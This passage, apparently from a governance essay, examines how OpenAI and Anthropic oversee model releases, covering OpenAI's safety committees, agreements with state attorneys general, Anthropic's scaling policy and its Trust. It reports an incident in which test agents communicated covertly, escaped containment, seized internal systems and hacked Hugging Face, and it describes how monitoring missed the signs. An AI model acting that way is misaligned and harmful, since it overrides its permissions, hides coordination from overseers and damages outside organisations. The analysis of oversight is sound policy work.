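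In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credited OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argued that a private company should not decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Strengthening the internal group would not resolve that objection, because its members would still work for OpenAI.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The group depends on other employees for its evidence, and in August 2026 there was a public disagreement about what had happened to those employees. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the newspaper said that responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity had moved to senior staff in existing teams.

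"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web. OpenAI said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Next Web admitted it should have asked for comment before publishing its first version, while the *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

The two accounts agree about most of the arrangement but differ on whether leaders in separate areas who report to one executive still make up a team. Constantin argued in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has it, or is at least in a position to put it together.

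This matters to the group because some dangers may be apparent only when findings from different subjects are considered together. A model might be slightly below High in cybersecurity and also unusually good at avoiding supervision, and the specialist in each area could find nothing alarming in their own results. Someone has to combine the findings before the group meets. The 2025 framework does not specify which team writes the Capabilities Report, so the reorganisation did not necessarily break any rule.

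Having one executive in charge of all three areas makes it clearer whom to ask when a report is poor, but it also means that much of what the group sees comes from people with the same boss. That seems a good reason for the group to routinely seek independent expert opinions on its evidence, which OpenAI's framework allows but does not require.

### Whether advice is enough

Speed is one argument for keeping the group advisory, but it only supports giving leadership the power to *stop* work quickly. OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra one night and announced restrictions the next day, and Appendix B has a fast track for risks that develop suddenly. Requiring a committee to reach a quorum and vote before anyone could act would have hindered that response. A veto over releases could have delayed Astra's launch, but not the restrictions.

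The better argument for keeping the group advisory is that one identifiable person is accountable for the result. If the group could block a release, a chief executive could blame it for a costly delay, and its members could blame one another after an accident. Under the present rules, the chief executive or a chosen delegate decides, and the board can dismiss a chief executive who decides badly. The group's members can also give a frank opinion without weighing revenue against risk, which is the decision-maker's job.

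A chief executive could overrule the group without answering to anyone for it, because the people who hold the chief executive to account may not know what the group advised. Appendix B does not require leadership to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation or to tell the directors about the rejection. The board's committee "will be given visibility into processes" and can demand reports, but it has to know that there is something to ask about. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it does not promise to publish what the group recommended.

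The main objection is that the members are employees advising the person who appointed them and who decides each year whether they stay. A member who hopes to be reappointed in January may hesitate to oppose a profitable launch in October, even if nobody threatens them. Leadership can also get a more favorable recommendation by choosing an agreeable chair, without replacing the other members.

For the same reason, a veto alone would achieve little. The chief executive could get a different answer by changing the group's members, as at the third invented company. The group would need to be independent first. The board's committee could appoint the chair and approve any removals, and a recommendation against release could go to that committee automatically if leadership wanted to launch anyway. The chief executive would still make almost every decision alone. The process would delay a release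 by perhaps a few days, and only when the chief executive and the group disagreed.

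## The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of directors that ranks above OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and can halt a release. It belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained written commitments about the committee's powers, so those powers no longer depend only on OpenAI's internal rules.

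### From advice to oversight

OpenAI's board formed the committee on May 28, 2024. Its job, according to OpenAI (2024), was to make recommendations to the full board, starting with a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led the committee, which also included directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined when he became a director in June. Five senior employees were also members, including the heads of security and of the Preparedness team. Because it included employees, this version of the committee could hardly have exercised the board's powers under Delaware law. Altman's membership also meant that the chief executive was advising the board on whether his own company's safeguards were good enough.

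The committee recommended changing this, and the board agreed. In September 2024, OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) announced an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. The announcement did not list Altman, Taylor or the five employees as members, but it did not explicitly say that Altman had left. Morris (2024) reported his departure in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*.

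Company leaders would now brief the committee on the safety tests for major releases, and the committee could delay a launch until they had dealt with its concerns. But OpenAI wrote that the committee would exercise this power "along with the full board", which left it unclear whether the committee could delay a model by itself. In February 2025 OpenAI described the same power without mentioning the full board. A written resolution that the directors signed on September 15, 2024, the day before the announcement, would settle the matter.

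### A charity and a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed separating the two. A new public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would hire its own staff to fund work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a campaign of advocacy groups and a former OpenAI employee, points out that the charity would have had no more say over the business than any other minority stockholder. The two attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change the plan.

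Under the restructuring that OpenAI completed on October 28, 2025, the charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the Foundation's stake at that date as 26 per cent and Microsoft's as roughly 27 per cent. The Foundation controls the company through a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole right to appoint directors. Directors can be removed by the Foundation or by a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, though the other stockholders can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

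Keeping a safety committee in the charity has two advantages. The charity's directors don't have to weigh stockholders' interests against the mission, as the company's directors normally do, and a state attorney general can sue them if they neglect the mission.

The committee belongs to the Foundation, so it has no automatic power over OpenAI Group, which is a separate corporation. If OpenAI Group's own board had created the committee, it could have delegated its powers to the committee under Section 141(c). The Foundation's directors can't delegate powers that belong to the company's board. They can replace that board, but this would be a drastic way to postpone a product. The committee therefore needs a contract with the company.

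### The California memorandum

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is an agreement between the state and the charity, dated October 27, 2025. Attorney General Rob Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, relying on a list of commitments from OpenAI. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, and disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

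Under *Clause 8*, the company's charter must require its directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues and to disregard stockholders' financial interests. The same rule applies to the committee's decisions. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. A director would break this rule by voting to launch a risky model because a delay would cost a billion dollars.

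However, a director may be able to justify the same vote by the mission. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed". A director who sincerely believes that putting AI in many hands makes the world safer can vote for an early release and comply with clause 8. The clause rules out one reason for launching, and directors rarely record that reason in the minutes.

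Under clause 9, the committee stays in the charity and keeps the powers set out in the September 2024 resolution. The company and the charity must also sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Delaware's 2024 provision on stockholder contracts makes this contract legally more secure than the agreement in *Moelis*.

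Normally the company would have to wait for the committee's consent. But the clause describes this right as "consistent with current practice", meaning the practice before the restructuring. If managers used to brief the committee and then launch unless someone objected, the company could argue that the contract requires only that.

*Clause 10* gives the committee's chair a seat on the charity's board and bars him from joining the company's. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, without a vote. He receives whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus anything further they get about AI safety and security. This improves on the joint safety board with Microsoft, which depended on others to bring it models. But if managers keep a problem from the company's directors, Kolter doesn't hear of it either.

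Clause 11 bears most directly on releases. The committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to require mitigation measures, up to halting a model's release, even where the risk thresholds would permit the release. It could therefore block a model that the Safety Advisory Group has found to be below High. It could also stop a model for deceiving its users, although deception is not among the abilities the Preparedness Framework tracks.

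The charity must notify the attorney general before it makes any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his permission. He could still argue that taking away the committee's power to halt a release would break the promise that it "will continue to have" that power.

Clause 14 gave OpenAI a year to ensure that one more director of the charity, besides the chair, served only on the charity's board.

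Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced similar commitments on October 28. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety and security and says it will not move to the company. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which the department takes to be "all of humanity" in OpenAI's case. Two states can therefore go to court if OpenAI weakens the committee.

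### The unpublished documents

OpenAI has not published the September 2024 resolution or the contract between the charity and the company. The memorandum quotes one phrase from the resolution, about overseeing safety processes and practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Neither the memorandum nor Delaware's announcement defines "safety and security", so outsiders have to guess which decisions need the committee's approval.

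The public release of a powerful new model must be covered, or the right would mean very little. Other cases are harder:

- Staff want to continue an internal test after a model has broken out of its isolated environment. The phrase about model development suggests that the committee has a say, but the only stop that clause 11 mentions is halting a release.
- The company signs a contract to supply a military customer. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to reveal whether the committee had reviewed its deal with the Pentagon.
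- The company lobbies against a safety law. The campaign regretted in 2025 that the mission-only rule did not explicitly extend to lobbying.

If the contract doesn't settle whether an action relates to safety, somebody at the company has to decide, and that person controls what reaches the committee. The memorandum also sets no quorum or voting rule for the committee and does not specify who can call a meeting.

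Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI could clear up the uncertainty about scope by releasing the relevant definition. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep some of the contract private, such as details of its security arrangements, but those reasons don't apply to a definition. California's attorney general should already have the wording, because clause 9 requires OpenAI to send him the contract and any material amendments promptly, so the scope may be clear to him even though it isn't to the public.

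OpenAI's employees may also not know who can stop a launch. The April 2025 Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and doesn't describe the two separate corporations or the power to halt a model below the thresholds, so an engineer who relied on it would have outdated information.

### Two requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* on May 12, 2026. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

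Kolter has an interest in presenting his committee as effective, but he was under oath, and colleagues could easily have contradicted an invented delay. The informal delays may be the more revealing part of his evidence. If a launch has to wait until the committee gets answers to its questions, the committee has something close to an approval right in practice, which supports the stronger reading of clause 9.

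"Requested" is still weaker than "require", the word in clause 11. Kolter may just have been polite, since a body that everyone knows can compel a delay seldom needs to do more than ask for one. Laster similarly thought that Moelis's unused vetoes had shaped what his directors proposed. Kolter's "sort of" also suggests that he wasn't choosing the word for its legal meaning. Alternatively, the executives may have considered the committee's request on its merits and agreed to it, in which case they made the decision.

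Because the executives never refused the committee, nobody has had to establish whether its view was final. This ambiguity could also affect the contract, because clause 9 ties the approval right to earlier practice. A company lawyer who wanted to narrow that right could point out that even the committee's chair had described its practice as making requests.

The published testimony does not identify the two models or give the length of the delays, and the requests may have come before or after the restructuring. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for better protection against biological weapons would both count as delays. Kolter's testimony provides some of the disclosure that Rosenbacke and colleagues want, but the evidence would be much stronger if it included the date, reason and outcome of each request.

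The press has sometimes described the committee's power in more definite terms than the published documents do. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026) relays TechCrunch's reporting that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases models such as Astra. According to OpenAI's own safety report, leadership judged Astra's safeguards sufficient. Both accounts can be true if leadership decides first and the committee then lets the decision stand.

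### The Hugging Face incident

Two months after Kolter testified, the Hugging Face breach confronted the committee with a problem that did not involve a release at all. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, along with a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together they give this sequence. ("Agents" are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves.)

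| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew and decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Began leaving one another messages during training, and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this in late May |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of an internal service during a hacking test | An alert reached on-call staff, who linked it to the test and advised that stopping the test was not required |
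| July 4–6 | Overloaded the same service until it failed | Responders found the break-in and made repairs, but their leaders did not grasp that agents had been communicating |
| July 7 | | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| July 8–13 | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, which OpenAI had not yet connected to its own models |
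| July 19–21 | Gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computer clusters | Security staff noticed on July 19 and began stopping the tests. OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day and told the public on July 21 |

People at OpenAI twice let the testing continue. The on-call staff made the first choice on June 27. Their choice was not absurd, since the test was meant to measure how well the models could hack, and the staff had reason to think the models were contained. The responders that day had already worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. Yet the leaders in charge of the response on July 5 did not know the message board existed, so the finding had not been passed even from one group of responders to the next.

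It is less clear who made the second choice. OpenAI says in its summary that "we restarted" the evaluations on the repaired service, but does not name anyone. Whoever approved the restart probably believed that the repairs had dealt with the problem. Under the rule that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, a named individual would have had to take responsibility for that decision before the tests resumed.

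The committee first appears in the public account on July 21, when OpenAI (2026) promised a thorough review with the committee's oversight. Fortune (2026) reported that a spokesperson repeated the promise three days later. It also reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions about the incident. Not For Private Gain reviewed the public record in September and could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and there is no known evidence that anyone did. The leaders of the July 5 response could have told the committee about the break-in, but not about the message board, because they didn't know about it.

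The committee's best-documented power is to halt a launch, which did not help in this incident because the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The committee's wider authority to require "mitigation measures" may well extend to stopping a test, and its oversight of model development suggests an interest in how OpenAI contains its models. But staff on call that weekend (June 27 was a Saturday) would have needed a rule requiring them to tell the charity's directors that a contained experiment was going wrong.

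Such a rule would not be hard to write. It could require staff to tell the committee's chair within a day whenever a model reached the internet without permission or took control of an internal system, and allow testing to resume only after a named officer had signed off on it. Kolter would then have heard about the problem in late May. He might have accepted the staff's reassurances, as the staff themselves did, but he would have had six weeks to ask questions.

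OpenAI has conceded that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals, and it plans to centralise how it handles incidents. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour. The committee was a natural choice to oversee the company's review because it is more independent than the managers who ran the tests, but it is badly placed to judge its own role, including whether it should have demanded reports on containment failures before July.

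### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that houses the safety committee, in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also covers up to a hundred defendants whom the state may identify later.

The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", after assuring the public that it strictly controlled and constantly monitored such tests. According to the complaint, in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and it failed to follow its internal policies. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with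 blog posts, other public material and redacted messages.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. Even if most were minor, a committee that oversees model development should have known the total and the trend.

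The complaint and OpenAI's technical report differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it found out only when Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that its own monitoring alerted it on July 19 and that it informed Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had publicly announced the intrusion on July 16, so OpenAI could have learned of the attack from that announcement without knowing that its own models were responsible.

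OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he cited the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also told the local CBS station the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

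The complaint of unequal treatment has some merit, because models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during testing in 2026. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident the most serious in scope and sophistication. But the complaint could backfire as a defence, because it is harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack if every major lab knew that models might behave this way.

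The state brought two claims, for unfair competition and public nuisance, and did not sue for breach of the memorandum. It wants court orders that change how OpenAI works, repayment of any profits from unlawful conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. No court has ruled on the allegations.

Bonta's nuisance claim can cover harm that a stockholder suit like Boeing's can't, because it concerns danger to people who may own no shares in OpenAI and have never used its products. But the opening of the complaint treats the charity and the company as a single "OpenAI", so it does not separate what managers did in June and July from what the charity's directors failed to ask. The directors' failure is the part relevant to the committee, and the case may produce documents that show what they failed to ask.

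### Part-time directors, mostly on both boards

The committee's members have other jobs, Kolter at Carnegie Mellon and D'Angelo at Quora. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the charity employs anyone to help them supervise the company. The hires the Foundation announced in March 2026 were to lead its grant programmes, finance and operations, as Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports, and the charity was still looking for an executive director. At the trial, Taylor described the charity as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

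Taylor had been asked about staff for safety research, so his answer doesn't prove that he thinks the charity has no supervisory role, though it fits the charity's lack of supervisory staff. Without its own analysts, the committee depends on briefings from the people whose work it reviews. Kolter's requests for more data show that members don't accept those briefings passively, but they can only ask about things they have reason to suspect.

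Clause 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the charity, free of charge, the staff, technology and other support it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the charity's board decides. The directors could use this clause now to get the committee a small team of engineers, so if the committee has no staff, they share the blame with the company. Engineers borrowed from the company would, however, be less independent than people the charity hired itself.

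The overlap between the boards is the more serious weakness. In early September 2026 the charity had ten directors, and all except Kolter also served on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced that two of them, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards in July. Vélez runs the digital bank Nubank and Vince runs the financial group BNY, both of which are OpenAI customers. By the campaign's count, six of the ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including D'Angelo, whose company is also a major customer.

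Directors with two roles must attend annual training on their separate duties, given by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. Training may help a conscientious director remember which role applies, but it can't separate the interests of the charity and the company when the same people speak for both. The approval right is a contract between these two corporations, which have largely the same directors, so in principle they could agree to narrow it. The attorney general would promptly receive a copy of the amendment and could challenge one that defeated the purpose of clause 9.

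The charity also has money at stake. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The campaign worries that this could make the committee favour speed. Clause 8 forbids members to consider stockholders' finances, and there is no evidence that they have done so, but the committee is part of the organisation that has the financial incentive.

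On September 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano would become the second director to sit on the charity's board but not the company's. He would also join the safety committee and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer. The OpenAI Foundation linked the appointment to its commitments to the attorneys general but did not say that it fulfilled clause 14. The appointment clearly satisfies Delaware's version of the clause, which required two charity-only directors within a year. California's version refers to a "current" director, and OpenAI had earlier written that an existing director would give up a company seat. OpenAI recruited a new director instead, so all nine shared directors stayed on both boards.

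Christiano's expertise makes him a significant addition. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center, and has evaluated advanced models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough personal estimate of that risk was 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He added that his joining was not an endorsement, though he was encouraged that the other members took the issues seriously. California's complaint later quoted his warning about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", attributing it to current and former employees.

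If all four members from 2024 are still serving, the committee now has five members, two of whom, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the company's board. Under Delaware's usual majority rule, the other three could outvote them. The charity's full board can presumably also change the committee's membership, and nine of that board's eleven directors are on the company's board too. The committee's refusal therefore looks secure against the company's managers, whose only vote is Altman's on the charity's board. It is less secure against the directors who sit on both boards. They would have to act with two attorneys general watching, but they could overturn the refusal by an ordinary vote unless the unpublished resolution prevents it.

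Clause 17 of the memorandum requires the company to report publicly, at least once a year, on its progress toward the mission. No report had appeared when Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026, and the campaign expected the first one around the anniversary in late October. The campaign wants the report to explain when the committee has halted or delayed a model, what staff it has, and how it learned of the failures that preceded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could report how many delays there were, how long they lasted, and whether anyone overruled the committee, all without revealing sensitive details about its models.

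## Anthropic's chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's chief executive shares the release decision with one employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that chooses most of the directors, normally hear about the decision afterwards. Anthropic needs approval from both only when it goes ahead largely because its rivals pose similar risks, and even then they approve a report and not the release itself. These rules are in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

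### From draft to decision

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Its own specialists assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The draft and the comments then go to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Together they make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or release plans that depend on it.

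The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Trust. Anthropic's directors can therefore read the staff's criticisms, but only after the two officials have approved the report. OpenAI's framework does not guarantee its directors access to such criticisms.

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each model launch. Each report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication, along with some riskier models that only staff use. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed, it publishes a separate analysis, but the approval steps in the policy refer only to Risk Reports. The clearest rule for an individual launch is in the Responsible Scaling Officer's job description, which includes approving "relevant model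 development or deployment decisions", though the policy does not define "relevant".

| Matter | Chief executive and officer | Board | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve | Told afterwards | Told afterwards |
| Risk Report that relies heavily on rivals' risks | Review and approve first | Must approve | Must approve |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
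| Choice of outside reviewers | No separate rule | Consulted | Must approve |
| Outside review of a report | No separate rule | No stated power to demand one | Can demand one |
| Proven breach with a material safety risk | The officer may receive the complaint | Told promptly | No stated role |

### What the officer can do alone

The officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy, oversees how the company carries it out, and receives reports of suspected breaches. The officer also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". For example, how broadly the officer reads "relevant" can affect how many launches come up for approval. OpenAI's framework gives nobody an equivalent power.

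Whether an officer could refuse a launch and keep the job is less clear. The policy describes the officer as a member of staff but does not specify who appoints or removes them. Unless the board has reserved that choice, the chief executive could presumably replace an officer who objected, as the chief executive of the third invented company replaced members of its release council. The policy protects employees from retaliation for reporting a breach, but an officer who withholds approval has not necessarily reported one.

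Other employees can raise concerns without going through either official. At least 200 of them receive the full Risk Report, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. If a complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must receive it. The board also gets a quarterly update on all such complaints, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate.

### The dropped commitment to pause

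The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In that first version, Anthropic also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer.

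The October 2024 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* expanded the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties and moved away from having the board approve tests in advance, because the best tests changed too often. It kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, though that commitment never required an automatic halt in every case. Under the May 2025 version, if the company could not immediately provide the safeguards a model needed, it would reduce the risk to acceptable levels by other means until it could.

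Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to meet a fixed standard regardless of what other developers did. The policy now separates the measures Anthropic expects to take whatever its rivals do from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic also publishes a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than hard commitments.

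Anthropic mainly argues that a careful developer that stops alone may make the world less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the developer that stopped could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes in the policy that this situation has not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member defended the more flexible approach as an alternative to the company binding itself in advance.

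Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. A promise to stop at a threshold depends on the judgement of whoever decides whether a model has reached it.

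In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly. He still thinks the change broke promises that other people had relied on, and that it will make it harder for developers and governments to cooperate.

The change also weakens the position of anyone inside the company who objects to a launch. In 2025 an officer could point to a required safeguard that was missing. Now the officer may have to argue that a model's benefits do not justify its risks, and the chief executive can reasonably disagree.

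Anthropic still has some conditional duties to delay, which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers at competitive cost or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. It must also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and its own are weaker. The first condition looks difficult to meet, since WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic and OpenAI as neck-and-neck. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may also pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom does not oblige anyone to pause.

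### Going ahead because rivals pose the same risk

The special case relies on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already create most of it.

Suppose four developers are about to release models that help attackers in the same way. The first release creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, and each of the other three adds one percentage point. A developer that expects the others to go ahead can justify its own release on the grounds that it adds only one point. If all four reason this way, together they create a 13 per cent risk that none of them has justified. Thompson's objection to the excuse that "someone else would have" done it applies here too.

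Anthropic requires its Risk Report to disclose more if it finds that AI systems like its own impose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparison with rivals. The report must then compare the rivals' capabilities and safeguards with Anthropic's, explain how the comparison affected its conclusion, and set out the benefits of continuing. It must also describe what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays "a major role in a decision to move forward", the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

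Approving the report means endorsing its reasoning, including its conclusion on whether the benefits justify the risks. The policy does not require the board or the Trust to vote separately on the release. If either refused to approve the report, Anthropic would lack an approval that its rules require, so it presumably should not go ahead with the release. But the policy does not state that a refusal halts a launch or withdraws a model already in use, and it has no procedure for handling a disagreement between the board and the Trust.

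The timing of Risk Reports creates another gap. Anthropic might publish a Risk Report in January that does not rely on rivals, then launch a much stronger model in March with a separate analysis that defends the launch mainly by pointing to a competitor's product. Because that analysis is not a Risk Report, Anthropic could argue that it needs no approval from the board or the Trust until the next report, which might not appear until July, after customers had used the model for four months. A cautious company would ask both bodies in March, but the wording does not clearly require it.

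The officer interprets the policy, and the officer and the chief executive approve the report. They therefore judge whether the comparison with rivals played a "major" role or only a partial one, and so whether their own decision needs further approval. OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had a similar weakness.

The Trust has some ways to check Anthropic's judgement. Since April 2026 Anthropic has had to brief it regularly, and the Trust can demand an outside review of any Risk Report. Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers but only has to consult the board about it. Anthropic does not yet require a review to finish before the board and the Trust consider the report. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it and then have 30 days to comment, so the board could approve it before a reviewer points out a serious flaw.

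### The Trust's power over the board

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023, along with a class of shares, Class T, that only the Trust holds. The Trust has five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They hold no shares in the company. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies the chair as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, joined the Trust in July 2026.

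Under the original plan, the Trust would elect a growing number of directors and reach a majority within four years. It had that majority by November 19, 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Trust's single Class T share elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (thezvi), which discusses Anthropic's pre-listing filing, notes that the terms for one of those four seats are more complicated. The Trust's majority may therefore be less secure than it appears.

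The Trust can also remove the directors it elects, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the filing gives it no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

Choosing directors is a slow way to stop a release. If Anthropic planned a launch for Friday, the trustees could try to persuade the current directors to halt it. If that failed, they would have to remove some of them, find qualified replacements, and hope that the new directors voted to stop the launch. The trustees could not order directors how to vote, because directors must use their own judgement. A director who learned more about the model might conclude that the launch should go ahead.

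The board can halt a launch, and four directors are enough if all seven vote. It has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not mention this committee, so the committee can stop a release only if the board has delegated that power to it.

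The Trust's majority makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. She is the chief executive's sister and also chairs the board.

### How the Trust could lose its power

The 2023 design allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Critics worried that a few big investors, such as Amazon and Google, might reach that threshold together. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a critic's reading of the company's charter before the listing, described a clause that seemed to keep the Class T stock in existence until the Trust chose otherwise, though the critic found this hard to believe.

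The listing shifted influence from the investors to the founders. Seven co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Google and Amazon hold shares that carry no general vote.

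Another class of shares gives employees votes on special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the Trust's independence depends partly on the people it is supposed to supervise, including the chief executive. Employees who have pledged shares to charity may be more willing than ordinary investors to protect the mission, but a long delay would also reduce the value of their gifts.

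The filing also covers the possibility that the Class T stock will cease to exist or pass to someone who is not bound by the mission. If it passes to such a person, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. Anthropic describes this planning as a way to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

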